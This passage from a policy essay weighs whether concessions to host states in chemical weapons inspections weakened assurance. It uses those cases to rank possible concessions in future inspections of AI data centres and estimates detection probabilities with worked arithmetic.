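L has to be more than nine times G at a 10% chance of detection, and more than four times G at 20%. A government that depends on foreign trade might lose that much. Assad's government was fighting for survival, and the OPCW penalised it by taking away some of its membership rights.

Defenders of the compromise reply that the alternative was no treaty. The record supports this for chemical weapons, because the American military was resisting strict inspections at its own bases in 1991. The biological convention suggests what the alternative would have looked like. But the argument can excuse almost any concession, since a negotiator can always say that the other side would otherwise have walked out. It is convincing only when somebody can identify which government refused which term. Nobody can yet do that for most AI inspection rules, because governments have not started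 to negotiate them.

On balance, the compromise on chemical weapons inspections was worthwhile. It let inspectors verify the destruction of declared weapons, including more than a thousand tonnes in Syria, and it provided a standing organisation that could investigate when Assad's successors opened the archives. It gave much less assurance that a state had no small hidden arsenal, and governments should not have relied on it for that. Stricter access rules alone would not have helped much.

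### Which AI concessions look cheap

The cases suggest the following ranking for AI. No government has inspected a rival's data centre, so the ranking relies on analogy. The last column therefore also shows where there is little evidence.

| Concession to the host | Likely cost in assurance | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cover customer names and unrelated equipment | Low, if nothing forbidden fits underneath | British trials protected real secrets, but Cooper describes no planted violation |
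| Let the host's staff handle machines under observation | Low, if the observation is continuous | Parchin and about 40 other IAEA cases |
| Report only the total from many model tests | Low, if inspectors can see more when a test fails | Arithmetic, without a trial between rivals |
| Let inspectors examine only a sample of racks | Low for large violations, high for small ones | Arithmetic, assuming the check recognises misuse |
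| Keep the inspection procedure secret | Moderate | The public dispute over Parchin |
| Test only for an agreed list of dangers | High, and rising as models change | Chlorine in Syria and unlisted nerve agents |
| Allow days of delay when the other side holds no earlier record | High | Parchin and the missing cylinders near Aleppo |
| Exempt sites without limiting their chips | High | Undeclared weapons sites in Syria |

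The evidence on delay is the strongest, because it comes from real inspections and shows that delay reduced assurance with both a suspicious host and a cooperative one. It probably understates the danger of delay for AI. Greengarden cites a forensic team that found traces of sarin and mustard gas in an Iraqi Kurdish village more than four years after an attack. Deleted computer records are more like chlorine, which disperses quickly, unless the other side already holds commitments to them.

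The case that covers reduce assurance only slightly is weaker. A trial in which some covers hide a forbidden item could show that this concession belongs with the ones that reduce assurance substantially.

Two improvements could compensate for a good deal of restricted access. In the invented example, suppose that a quota makes governments always willing to request inspections, while their chance of suspecting the right site stays at 62.5%. Suppose also that tamper-evident records raise the chance that evidence survives from 50% to 90%. The overall chance of detection would then be:

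0.625 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.69 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.22, or about 22%

This more than doubles the original 10% without giving inspectors access to any more rooms, whereas full access alone would raise it only to 14%. The host would have to accept permanent recording devices in exchange for keeping rooms closed, and some governments may prefer to admit inspectors. The gain also depends on the devices working against a hostile state, which engineers have yet to prove. If the devices failed and the chance that evidence survives fell back to 50%, the overall chance would be about 12%, even with the quota.
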